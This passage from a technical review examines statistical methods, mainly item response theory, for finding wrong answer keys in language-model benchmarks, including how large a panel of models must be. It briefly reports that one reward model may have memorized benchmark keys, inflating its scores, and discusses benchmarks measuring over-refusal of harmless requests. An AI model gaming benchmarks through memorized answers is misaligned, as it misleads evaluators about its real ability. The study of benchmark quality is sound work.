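| Item-rest correlation | 98.0 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 67.2 |
| Estimated ceiling | 95.0 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| Failures among all models | 80.0 | 73.5 | 81.7 | 66.2 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 95.0 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 70.9 |

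Plain two-parameter discrimination does well in the first 100 items and then deteriorates quickly. The share of flagged items that were mislabeled falls from 95% at 100 items to 72.5% at 200, so only about 50 of the second hundred were mislabeled, compared with 92 for the method that compares falling and rising curves. At 200 items, two-parameter discrimination is no better than counting how many models fail each item. Land and Bikel suggest that a curve without a floor or ceiling has to represent a low ceiling through its discrimination or difficulty, which obscures the pattern.

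The item-rest correlation needs no curve fitting and is as good as the best method for the first 100 items, so someone with a week for review might as well use it. It is less useful further down the ranking, where a low correlation often means only that an item has little to do with ability.

Counting failures among the ten most able models comes closest overall to the best method, the comparison of curves. It found 183 mislabeled items in its top 200, compared with 190 for the comparison of curves. Over 874 items, the gap is about 21 defects. The ten-model count is less precise in its first 100 items than in its first 200, probably because it can take only 11 values, so many items tie for first place and their order is partly arbitrary.

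This simple count probably works so well because the ten best models can solve nearly all the sound items in these benchmarks, so their failures usually point to a bad answer key. If the best models still found a benchmark hard, they would fail many sound items too, and the count would flag those items for review. The comparison of curves would mostly not flag them, since weaker models don't do better on them.

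Unlike the other methods, the trained classifier (XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method) had the advantage of learning from the reference labels of other items. It still did worse than the comparison of curves, perhaps because its inputs came from a single four-parameter fit, which can miss an inverted pattern.

### Whether the reference labels are independent

One objection to using GPT-5.4 as the judge is that it is itself a strong model and may share the mistakes of the strong models whose arguments it reads. An item ranks high when strong models reject its key, so if they share a mistaken belief, the ranking will flag a sound item and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. Zhou and colleagues found that judging models miss more errors in strong models' solutions, which makes a wrong confirmation more likely because a shared mistake would come with a coherent argument.

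Land and Bikel replied by removing GPT-5.4 from the panel and repeating the whole fit. The new ranking correlated at 0.999 with the old one, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. This shows that GPT-5.4's answers were not determining the ranking, but one model among 114 was unlikely to have much influence anyway. A bias shared by many models is a more serious worry, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that their test doesn't address it.

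Their own reading of the 522 items is better evidence. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes upheld the key when "subjective" would have been more accurate. Another item, which they classed as mislabeled, required at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The preferred response had seven valid ones and an alternative had eight. GPT-5.4 upheld the key, apparently because it relied on miscounts in the arguments of models that agreed with the key. Wrongly upholding keys makes the measured precision too low.

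Land and Bikel don't report how often their verdicts differed from GPT-5.4's. They also knew that their own method had flagged every item they read. A second group of reviewers would give a more convincing estimate of how often flagged items are defective if they judged a mix of flagged and unflagged items without knowing which were which.

Many items, though, can be checked without a judge, so shared bias among language models can't explain their defects. One item requires the length of the path of prey that falls from a hawk along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. Integrating gives 209.1 metres, but the answer key gives 198.7. In another item, a JavaScript function should return two counts. The response marked as worse returns both, but the response marked as better puts them in round brackets, so JavaScript returns only the second. A third item requires an average rounded to the nearest integer,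 but the preferred Rust code always rounds down.

Preference items are less clear-cut, even those labeled "mislabel". One asks for the fraction equal to 0.72666…, which is 109/150. The preferred response gives 242/333 and the other gives 8/11, both wrong. Land and Bikel ruled that the key was wrong because the 8/11 response made fewer mistakes, although 242/333 is about ten times closer to the right value. In another item, both responses find the correct area of 50, and Land and Bikel ruled against the key because of missing brackets in a formula. Both are poor items that a reviewer would be right to remove, but a reader who sees "95% mislabeled" would expect a simpler kind of error.

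The 3% defect rate among unflagged items is based on GPT-5.4's judgments alone. If nearly all strong models agree with a wrong answer key, GPT-5.4 sees their good arguments for it and at most some weak models' arguments against it. The true rate is therefore probably higher.

### Where the defects came from

Most of the defects that Land and Bikel found by hand came from mechanical rules for deciding which answer is right. The largest source of these defects is RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Its developers started with pairs of one good and one flawed response, then rewrote each response in three styles, ranging from concise to detailed with formatting. The hard subset pairs a concise good response with a detailed flawed one to test whether reward models prefer style to substance.

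In some pairs, the concise version is too short to answer the request. For "How do you make escargot?", the response marked as better is a one-sentence summary of the recipe, while the one marked as worse gives ingredients, measurements, an oven temperature and a baking time. Every generative model chose the full recipe, so Land and Bikel removed this item, among others, before fitting the IRT model.

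The ranking did flag other items with the same fault. In one, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, but the preferred response only restates the task in a sentence, with no code. The method flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat subset, 15% in the easy subset and 13% in the normal one. All three subsets use the same underlying pairs, so the shortening probably accounts for much of the difference.

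RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models, uses a different rule with a similar effect. For some prompts, its developers took responses from two models, one of which usually beat the other, and marked the usual winner's response as better. They checked the order by hand, but errors remained. One prompt asks the model to imagine being a climber on the summit of Mount Everest and describe its emotions and the view. The preferred response starts by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the other plays the part.

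Results on programming items depend on the environment in which the tests run. In one item, the losing solution crashed because it used an efficient method from a third-party library that the test environment lacked. The winning solution ran without errors but was too slow for the time limit on the website where the problem originally appeared. Land and Bikel class this item as subjective. Its label shows which program could run in that environment, but is weak evidence of which program is better.

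Other defects came from older benchmarks. The hawk question began as a textbook calculus problem with the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, converted it to a ten-option question, and the key changed to 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, which tests models as judges, then reused the question and the wrong key. It asks judges to choose between a response with 198.7 and one with 202.7, which are both wrong.

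Converting a question can also make it ambiguous. One MMLU question asks for the most common way a virus kills a cell, and the keyed answer is that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added options written by a language model, and one of them, that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, is equally defensible.

The remaining items have no single best answer. In one of them, two responses contain Rust programs with no meaningful differences, and only the surrounding explanation and an example differ. It still scored 0.302, well above many items with plain errors. Land and Bikel found that such items mostly appear lower in the ranking, which explains much of the drop in precision there, but you can't tell from an item's score what kind of defect it has.

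These sources also make the precision figures less certain. RM-Bench supplies about half of all items but 596 of the 874 flagged ones (68%). It has three versions of each response, so one underlying pair can produce up to nine items, and Land and Bikel note that an error in the original pair spreads to all of them. The top 200 items therefore contain fewer than 200 separate errors. If a few large groups of variants were removed or judged differently, the 95% could shift by more than ordinary sampling error would suggest.

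### Depth, error rate and definition

Land and Bikel's 95% and Truong and colleagues' 84% don't show which method is better, because the studies reviewed different shares of their items. Land and Bikel's top 200 is about 1% of their items, while Truong and colleagues' 50 questions are a fifth of MMLU's clinical knowledge section. If only 25 of that section's 252 questions were defective, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 50%, because only 25 of the 50 reviewed questions could be defective. A precision of 84%, or 42 defects in 50 questions, requires an error rate of at least 4% in GSM8K but at least 17% in clinical knowledge. Land and Bikel's full list of 874 is 4.6% of their items, close to the 5% of GSM8K and MedQA that reviewers read, so its precision of 81% may be fairer to compare with Truong and colleagues' best result.

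The error rate of the benchmark matters just as much. By the reference labels, Land and Bikel's method flags about 56% of defective items and 0.9% of sound ones. Suppose those two rates stayed the same on a new benchmark of 10,000 items. The precision would then depend only on how many of the items were defective:

| Defective items | Defective items flagged | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
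| 100 (1%) | 56 | 92 | 38% |
| 660 (6.6%) | 372 | 87 | 81% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,126 | 74 | 94% |

On a carefully checked benchmark, most flagged items could therefore be sound. A team that has already repaired its worst items can expect lower precision in the next round, even if the method works as well as before.

The share of flagged items that prove defective can depend heavily on what counts as a defect. In the multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark, 16 items scored above 0.05. Land and Bikel found that all of them have two options with the same mathematical answer in different notation, such as "20" and "20%". They class the example they print as subjective because both the keyed option and its equivalent are correct. If the other 15 are also subjective, precision for this benchmark is 100% when ambiguous items count as defects and zero when only wrong keys do.

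## Sound items that get flagged and defects that do not

Land and Bikel's audit flagged six of its 165 GPQA Diamond questions. They counted these six among their false alarms because they assumed that all of that benchmark's keys were correct. Experts wrote the questions, and each one entered the benchmark only if two other experts independently chose the keyed answer. All six seem to have been flagged because weaker models choose almost at random, while stronger ones converge on one plausible wrong option.

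### When strong models share a wrong answer

A wrong key would produce the same passes and fails, and a record of the letters the models chose would not show whether the key is wrong. If the key is C and most strong models choose D, D may be a trap for strong models or the right answer, and somebody has to work out which.

Nobody has done that for the six questions, and there is some reason to doubt that their keys are correct. The method flags about 0.9% of the items that the reference labels mark as sound, so it should flag one or two of 165 sound questions. It would flag six or more by chance about once in 200 tries. Either GPQA has unusually many traps, which is plausible because its writers designed the wrong options to fool non-experts, or some of its keys are wrong.

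The two questions with the highest scores depend on professional judgment. One asks what researchers should do before they simulate how an invented molecule with many possible forms binds to a protein. The keyed answer is to combine computer predictions with preliminary laboratory tests. The leading alternative is to analyze all the forms and prioritize those most likely to be active. The other asks which of four data problems in genomics most often cause errors that are hard to spot. The keyed answer lists two, and the leading alternative adds a third.

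A question about the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars would be easier to check, because an astronomer could repeat the calculation and compare the result with the key, about 12.6, and the leading alternative, about 3.9. The remaining three questions scored 0.016 or less, so their results are at most about six times as probable under the falling curve. Raising the cutoff from zero to 0.05, the level above which Land and Bikel read items by hand, would remove those three flags.

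A few doubtful answer keys matter more now that models have nearly solved the benchmark. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the best score in September 2026 was 95.45%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. The six flagged questions are 3.6% of those in the audit, so they could account for most of the best models' remaining errors.

Results from newer models may help to distinguish a trap from a wrong key. The pass rate on a trap should rise again as better models learn to reject it, while the pass rate on an item with a wrong key should stay low. A late rise would be weak evidence of a trap, though, because newer models may have trained on the published answers.

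### Safety benchmarks that reward opposite behavior

Sound items can also have falling curves when a benchmark combines abilities that are negatively related. The clearest example is Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of eight safety benchmarks, which covers 192 models and 5,255 items. Most of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones.

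They estimated each model's ability separately on each of the eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of factors behind those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
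| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Ability on HarmBench correlated strongly with ability on SORRY-Bench (0.89), and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. AHB, another set of harmful requests, even had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

The names of the factors are interpretations. Do-Not-Answer belongs to the truthfulness factor, for example, even though it consists of harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by string matching, so the contextual-harm factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. The evidence is stronger for at least two abilities than for a third. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the items directly, two abilities scored best on one of their criteria, but adding a third still improved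 predictions of held-out models' results.

A single ability scale can make sound items look defective. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones that look harmful, while a permissive model refuses 50% and 10%. The cautious model then passes more of the harmful requests (95% against 50%) but fewer of the harmless ones (40% against 90%). If caution counts as ability, the pass rate on the harmless requests falls from 90% to 40% as ability rises, even though every grade is right.

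Which items look defective depends on how many of each kind the analyst includes. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318 usable items, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench together have 734. An analyst who pooled these three and ranked models by total score would probably rate permissive models as more able and flag the items that reward refusing harmful requests. In the one-scale fit to all eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard had the negative loading and supplied 26% of the items, so an audit on that scale could flag hundreds of sound items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report the negative relations by benchmark but do not count the individual items with negative slopes.

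The same conflict makes the total score a poor measure of safety. In their summary of the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that an average can count one behavior several times or cancel it out with its opposite. For the three refusal benchmarks, reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the rank correlation between a 25-item test and the full composite from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed composite measures how strict a model is, but people still have to decide how strict it should be.

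### Models that favor one answer

Differences between models can also distort slopes within a single task. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model places every model and every item as a point on a map. A model's chance of passing an item is

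P(pass) = σ(θ + β − distance),

where β is the item's easiness and the distance is measured on the map. If θ + β is 1, an item at distance 0.5 from the model has a pass probability of 0.62, and an item at distance 3 has one of 0.12. Two models with the same θ can therefore have very different chances on the same item, which the two-parameter model does not allow.

Luo and colleagues found that nearby items often had the same correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items with the answer "Yes" and 128 with "No". The model BgGPT passed every "Yes" item and no "No" item, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. A much stronger model, calme, passed 111 of the "Yes" items and 118 of the "No" items. BgGPT therefore beat calme on the "Yes" items, although its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 29% and calme's was 73%. The simplest explanation is that BgGPT answered "Yes" every time, but the records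 contain only passes and fails, so they can't prove it.

Luo and colleagues were not looking for wrong answer keys, but a habit like this would affect an audit for them in a predictable way. Suppose weak models answer "Yes" 90% of the time whatever the correct answer, and strong models are right 95% of the time.

| Correct answer | Key | Weak models' pass rate | Strong models' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
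| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When weak models tend to answer "Yes", a key that is wrongly "Yes" is easy to find because the item's curve falls steeply, but a key that is wrongly "No" leaves the curve almost flat because nearly every model fails. If the weak models answered "Yes" every time, sound "Yes" items would also have slightly falling curves. Adding models that tend to answer "No" to the panel would reduce both problems.

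Answer habits also affect which models count as strong. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini passed 3,253 items, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B passed 3,239, but on 2,158 items one passed and the other failed. Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse on items with a particular correct answer. When they excluded this term from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

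The adjusted ranking may not be better. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by scoring option letters and by scoring the full text of the options. Adjusting the letter-based ranking lowered its correlation with the text-based one from 0.98 to 0.88. Scoring the text instead of the letters may be safer than adjusting the ranking. With the same prompt, items with the same correct answer clustered less strongly when Luo and colleagues scored the text.

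### Items that every model passes or fails

Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so the ranking cannot flag them. On 1,658 of them, that answer matched the key. The key to any of these 1,658 can be wrong only if all the models made the same mistake or memorized the same wrong answer. Such errors are probably rare, but no statistic based on passes and fails can detect them.

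The other 27 items are the ones that every generative model failed. Land and Bikel judged 22 of them to be mislabeled and five to be subjective. Fifteen of the 22 come from the hard chat subset of RM-Bench, and most of those have the overly short preferred responses described earlier. One mislabeled item from another subset has a prompt about why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The preferred response is about school safety in China, while the rejected one says that clouds are harmless.

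Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Four of the 22 mislabeled items are variants of one problem, simplifying 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5). The response marked as preferred in the key omits the brackets when copying the expression but still reaches the correct answer, 29/19. Land and Bikel ruled against the key because the other response copies the expression correctly. A reviewer who judged only the final answer would not call these four keys wrong.

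One of the subjective items may even have a sound key. The item, from a subset on factual accuracy, asks for ten flashcards on genetics. The response the key marks as better does not follow the requested format. The other does, but it contains errors, such as describing GenBank, a database of gene sequences, as software for assembling them. Every generative model chose the response with the errors, so unanimous failure can mean that all the models applied the wrong criterion.

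Exam questions that nearly every model fails are a more mixed group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and checked against the original exam materials every multiple-choice question that at most one model passed. It found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see. A question without its image or context is defective as a test of the model, even though its key is correct.

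The models' choices can help separate wrong answer keys from hard questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical exam questions that all 12 models in their comparison missed and flagged those where at least eight models chose the same wrong option. If 12 models guessed independently among three wrong options, at least eight would agree about 6% of the time. Real models are not independent, and a tempting wrong option like those in GPQA would also produce this agreement, so a reviewer still needs to check each flagged question.

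Letting models reject the question also helps. In Land and Bikel's comparisons of two responses, the generative models could answer "tie". One item asks whether a function is even, odd or neither, and both responses correctly say that it is even. Of the 108 generative models, 100 answered "tie". A matrix of passes and fails would record these answers as failures and make the item look extremely hard. Of the 137 items that Land and Bikel removed for tied or invalid answers, 120 were code and mathematics items from RM-Bench. In all the examples they print, the two responses are about equally good or equally bad.

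### Graders that change their verdicts

An item's slope can look normal even when its grader is unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some models' responses more than once and checked how often the grades changed. On Do-Not-Answer, the median model received a different grade on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where a program grades responses by their similarity to reference answers, the median was 25%.

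Suppose the TruthfulQA grader caused all of these changes by reversing verdicts at random. It would have to reverse about 15% of verdicts for two runs to disagree on 25% of items. In the notation used earlier, r and f would both be 0.15, and an item-rest correlation of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35, which is too ordinary for the ranking to flag. Some of the changes surely came from the models' wording rather than the grader, but a grader that sensitive to wording has a problem too. Grading the same stored responses twice would reveal random errors in a judging model, and generating new responses would reveal sensitivity to wording. Either check takes much less work than reviewing every item.

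### Wrong keys that models have learned

A model that has trained on a benchmark's wrong answers will give those answers. If many strong models have done so, the item's pass rate no longer falls as ability rises. Suppose weak models pass a two-option item with a wrong key 40% of the time, and strong models that have never seen the key pass 5% of the time. If 37% of the strong models have memorized the key, the two groups have the same pass rate. If more of them have, the item looks sound. The contaminated models will also have memorized correct keys, which raises their estimated ability and gives their results more influence on the slope.

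The best-documented suspected case is the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items that Land and Bikel's method had flagged. Its peers agreed on 38%, which was within the range of the generative models. Skywork's agreement was not unusual on flagged multiple-choice questions about facts. One such model among 114 can hardly change an item's slope, so the result casts doubt on Skywork's benchmark scores more than it explains missed errors.

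It does not prove either of the causes suggested earlier, overlapping training data or tuning towards the benchmarks. The model's training set contains 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, but Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the developers have not released the set. The model could also share a labeling rule with the benchmark. For example, a model trained to resist heavy formatting would match many of the wrong keys in RM-Bench's hard subset even if its training data did not include them.

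Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for prior exposure more directly. They gave 14 models only the answer options of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they answered the other questions about as accurately as the ones they had reconstructed. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, so reconstructing it does not prove prior exposure. The test also does not show whether a model has learned the answer key, which could hide an error from an audit.

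### What the remedies cost

Fitting each topic separately keeps items from looking defective only because they test a different ability from the rest. This is easy for OR-Bench-Hard, which has more than 1,000 items, but much harder for the coding part of JudgeBench, which has 37. A model that passes half of those 37 items has a standard error of about eight percentage points on its pass rate, so the ranking of the models becomes uncertain. Land and Bikel used one ability scale for everything, and they acknowledge that this may be too restrictive for specialized models. Fitting by topic also does not help with traps in GPQA or a habit of answering "Yes", because both occur within a topic.

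A model with several abilities can keep all the items together but has many more parameters. With four abilities, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to about 25,000 parameters to estimate from the results of 134 models. The extra flexibility can also hide defects. For example, a second ability could capture a tendency to favor short answers. The RM-Bench items with overly short preferred responses would then fit the model well, and the audit would miss them. An analyst who uses several abilities should read the items behind each one before accepting it as something the benchmark ought to measure.

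A separate list of items that every model fails takes little work to check when the list is short, as it was for Land and Bikel. On a very hard benchmark, or a set of coding tasks that no model can yet solve, the list may be long and consist mostly of sound items.

Reading the models' full responses is the most reliable remedy, but it takes the most work. Land and Bikel would read 522 items, which would take 87 hours at ten minutes each. Some faults are visible only in the full responses. In one JudgeBench item, two responses both give the correct answer, 4. The prompt had asked for the answer in bold, and one response ended with "bold 4". The model that extracted the final answers returned the word "bold" for that response, so the benchmark treats two correct responses as one right and one wrong. Reading the responses to the six GPQA questions would take very little time, but the reviewers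 would have to include an astronomer, a geneticist and a chemist.

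## How many models are needed

Each statistic used to rank items is estimated from one column of the response matrix, which has one entry per model. With few models, a sound item can get a negative item-rest correlation by chance. How often that happens depends on the number of models, how widely their abilities range, and how much they have in common.

### A calculation with 1,000 items

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 are defective. With an unlimited number of independent models, each sound item would have an item-rest correlation of 0.3 and each defective one −0.3. The analyst flags every item whose estimated correlation is below zero.

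An approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the chance of a mistake. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

and the estimate of z from n models has a roughly normal error with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.3, z is 0.31. With 30 models the standard error is 1/√27, or 0.19, so a sound item's true value is 1.61 standard errors above zero. A normal error is large enough to push it below zero 5.4% of the time, which produces 51 false flags among 950 sound items. By symmetry, 94.6% of the defective items stay below zero, which is 47 of the 50. Precision is therefore 47 out of 98, or 48%.

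| Models | Standard error of z | Sound items flagged | Defective items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.29 | 135 | 43 | 24% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 51 | 47 | 48% |
| 60 | 0.13 | 9 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 50 | 98% |

Even 15 models find 43 of the 50 defects. Larger panels mainly reduce false alarms, which matter a lot here because sound items outnumber defective ones by 19 to 1. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were defective, precision with 60 models would be 51% instead of 84%.

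A stricter cutoff improves precision when the panel is small. If the analyst with 15 models flags only items with an estimated correlation below −0.5, the list shrinks to about ten defective items and one or two sound ones, a precision of 88%, but 40 defects go unflagged. With 30 models and a cutoff of −0.3, the list contains 25 defective items and probably no sound ones.

Fisher's formula assumes normally distributed scores, so it is only approximate for pass/fail results. Treating all sound items as having the same correlation is a bigger simplification. Real benchmarks contain sound items whose true correlation is close to zero, for example because nearly every model passes them. A cutoff at zero flags about half of these items, even if the panel grows from 15 models to 15,000.

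### Estimating a curve and finding its direction

Psychometricians usually analyze exam questions using responses from thousands to tens of thousands of people, according to Truong and colleagues, while AI benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), which extends the two-parameter model to response times, evaluates its method on 500 and 1,000 simulated people taking tests of 20 or 30 items, which gives at least 16 people per item. Land and Bikel's audit had far more items than models, with 168 items per model.

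Suppose every model's ability is already known and abilities follow a standard normal distribution. For an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0, the standard error of the estimated a is then about 3.3/√n, where n is the number of models. With 1,000 models, a 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.7. With 30, it runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so the item could be nearly useless or excellent.

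But the interval for 30 models doesn't include zero. If the key were reversed and a were −1.5, the interval would run from −2.7 to −0.3, and the analyst would know that the curve falls but not how steeply. An audit needs only the direction, at least for the worst items. Shortening a benchmark to its 100 most informative items also requires knowing the steepness, which takes much more data.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well IRT fitting programs work on benchmark data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, used them to generate artificial response matrices from three common IRT models, and fitted the matrices with four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions. Because they knew the true parameters, they could measure the error in the estimates.

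The first method, marginal maximum likelihood, finds the item parameters that make the results most probable, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and summarizes them. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution instead of sampling. The fourth method uses a pair of neural networks, like those Zhou and colleagues trained on 12 models' results in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

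Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators can become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. Methods that scale to these benchmarks can give unreliable item parameters, and even unreliable model rankings, when there are few models or their abilities are far from normally distributed. An analyst with 30 models and 20,000 items can run into both problems.

A typical panel of AI models mixes small open models with a few frontier ones, so their abilities are often skewed or clustered. Suppose ten models have abilities near −1, ten have abilities near +1, and none are in between. If the weak group fails an item and the strong group passes it, a steep curve fits equally well with its midpoint anywhere between the groups. The data therefore can't determine the difficulty b, though they clearly show that the curve rises. This makes the warning by Jiang and colleagues more serious for people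 who quote difficulties and discriminations than for people who only want a list of items to inspect, although it also applies in part to auditors who rank items by fitted discrimination a.

Other methods aim to reduce the amount of data needed to fit an item response model. Each new test taker adds an unknown ability. *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* removes the abilities from the two-parameter model by integrating over them analytically, so the model can be fitted to small samples. Land and Bikel's two-stage fit, which holds the abilities fixed, serves a similar purpose.

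### Removing models from a panel

Experiments with real benchmarks support the idea that a short list needs fewer models. Land and Bikel sorted their 114 models by ability and kept every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth one. They repeated this from every possible starting point and averaged the results. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked items had wrong labels, excluding subjective items. It compares ranking by falling and rising curves with ranking by the number of failures among the ten most able models.

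| Models | Falling against rising curve | Failures among the ten ablest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% | 89.0% | +9.0 |
| 57 | 97.0% | 88.0% | +9.0 |
| 29 | 90.0% | 86.2% | +3.8 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 84.7% | +0.5 |
| 7 | 71.0% | 75.0% | −4.0 |

Halving the panel lowers precision by one percentage point. Fifteen models still reach 85%. Their precision was only 24% in the calculation above, but that calculation flags every item with a negative correlation, whereas the table covers only the 100 most suspicious of about 19,000 items. The reference labels mark about 1,260 of the 19,000 as defective, so the top 100 can contain at most 8% of the defects. With the strict cutoff of −0.5, which also selects only the most extreme items, 15 models had a precision of 88% in the calculation. The table doesn't show how quickly precision would fall in the next few hundred items, where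 a small panel probably does much worse.

Seven models are too few. Seven results can form only 126 patterns with at least one pass and one fail, so many items have identical results, and no statistic can rank one of these above another. Items can also look defective by chance. If an item has nothing to do with ability and each model has a 50% chance of passing it, the probability that some number of the weakest models pass and all the others fail is 6 in 128. Among 1,000 such items, about 47 would look perfectly inverted. With 15 models, the probability is 14 in 32,768, and the expected number is less than one.

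With 15 models or fewer, fitting curves has little or no advantage over counting failures among the ten best models. Land and Bikel note that what this count measures changes as the panel shrinks. The ten best of 114 models are all strong, but the ten best of 15 include mediocre ones, and in a panel of seven the statistic counts all failures. On a very hard benchmark, where good models also fail many sound items, a team with seven models could not expect 75%.

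These percentages are also averages over several panels, while a team has only one. Truong and colleagues give a better idea of how much results vary between panels. They put their GSM8K models in random order ten times, added them one by one, and after each addition measured how many of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The share of invalid questions rose with the number of models, and the differences between the ten orderings shrank. Random panels are also closer to what a team might have than panels chosen at even steps of ability.

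The paper recommends 60 to 80 models, including large ones, and suggests updating the panel every quarter as new models come out. Two of its nine benchmarks had fewer, with 41 models for AIR-Bench and 40 for ThaiExam. Sixty is a sensible target for reviewing 50 questions out of 1,000, but that figure comes from GSM8K alone, where perhaps 30% of the questions are invalid in this data. The same panel would give more false alarms on a benchmark where only 1% of the questions are defective.

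Hardy and colleagues compared statistics on subsamples of 50 models and 200 items, which left out 40 of the 90 models and four-fifths of the items. This did limited damage to the ranking as a whole. Over 20 draws from GSM8K, the AUC of two-parameter discrimination averaged 0.83, compared with 0.87 on the full data, and the signed isotonic R² had the same two values. (The table's caption calls the subsample figures percentile ranks, but they appear to be AUCs, because statistics that carry no information have exactly 0.50.) At 0.83, a reviewer would see 17% of the good items before a typical bad one, instead of 13%.

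On high-school mathematics, the same discrimination parameter had a higher AUC in the subsamples (0.83) than on the full data (0.71). Less data should not improve an estimate. The fit to the full matrix may have gone wrong, or requiring each subsample to contain enough bad items may have changed the mix of items. Either would be a reason to distrust small differences between statistics on this benchmark.

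Hardy and colleagues also varied both the number of items, from 8 to 512, and the number of models, from 40% to 110% of the original number. They drew models with replacement, so 99 draws from GSM8K's 90 models contain only about 60 different ones on average, and 36 draws contain about 30. Across this range, the signed isotonic R² was the most reliable of the pairwise statistics, ahead of φ. To summarize the results, they ranked the statistics at each combination of sizes and counted each ranking as a vote. This identifies the most robust statistic but doesn't show how much accuracy every statistic loses with 30 models.

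### The range of ability

By taking models at regular intervals, Land and Bikel kept nearly the whole range of ability in every panel. Their 15 models stretched from weak to frontier. A company that tests 15 of its own recent checkpoints has the same number of models but a much narrower range, and correlations shrink when the range does. If r is the item-rest correlation in a wide panel, and the narrow panel has u times the spread of ability, the usual correction is

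r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If the models' abilities are spread half as widely, a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.16. The analyst would then need about 380 models to regain the 98% precision that 100 models gave in the first calculation. Adding a few much weaker and much stronger models is easier, and old models are useful for this.

Strong models matter most, because only models that can solve an item can reveal that its key is wrong. Weak models that guess on a four-option item pass a quarter of the time, whether the item is mislabeled or too hard for every model, so adding 100 of them would hardly help. If four models in the panel can solve a mislabeled item, all four fail it, but four models guessing on an impossible item would also all fail 32% of the time. With 16 models, that chance falls to 1%. Land and Bikel also warn that their method loses resolution on benchmarks with few high-ability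 models.

An analysis of MMLU shows that even a large panel can achieve little without them. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Masayuki Takayama and Shohei Shimizu fitted two-parameter curves to results for 6,544 model entries, nearly all from Hugging Face's archived Open LLM Leaderboard. Their fit does not allow negative discriminations, so the lowest possible value is zero. That was the value for 5 of 193 items in high-school government and politics and 121 of 270 in high-school mathematics.

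It is hard to believe that 45% of the mathematics answer keys are wrong. The remaining items had a median difficulty 2.3 standard deviations above the leaderboard's average model. If abilities were normally distributed, only about 65 of the 6,500 entries would be above that level. Takayama and Shimizu conclude that mathematics is relatively difficult for these models and separates them poorly. In an audit of this matrix, it would be hard to distinguish a wrong key from a question that almost no model in it can answer, and adding several thousand entries of the same ability would not change that.

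### Why related models count for less

Fisher's formula treats each model as a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer often share training data, an architecture and a fine-tuning recipe, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect. If a sample consists of groups of m members whose errors have a correlation of ρ within each group, its effective size is

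n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, a panel of 60 models, five from each of 12 developers, is equivalent to 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent models. In the calculation with 1,000 items, this lowers precision from 84% to 32%. With ρ = 0.25, the same panel is equivalent to 30 independent models, and precision is 48%.

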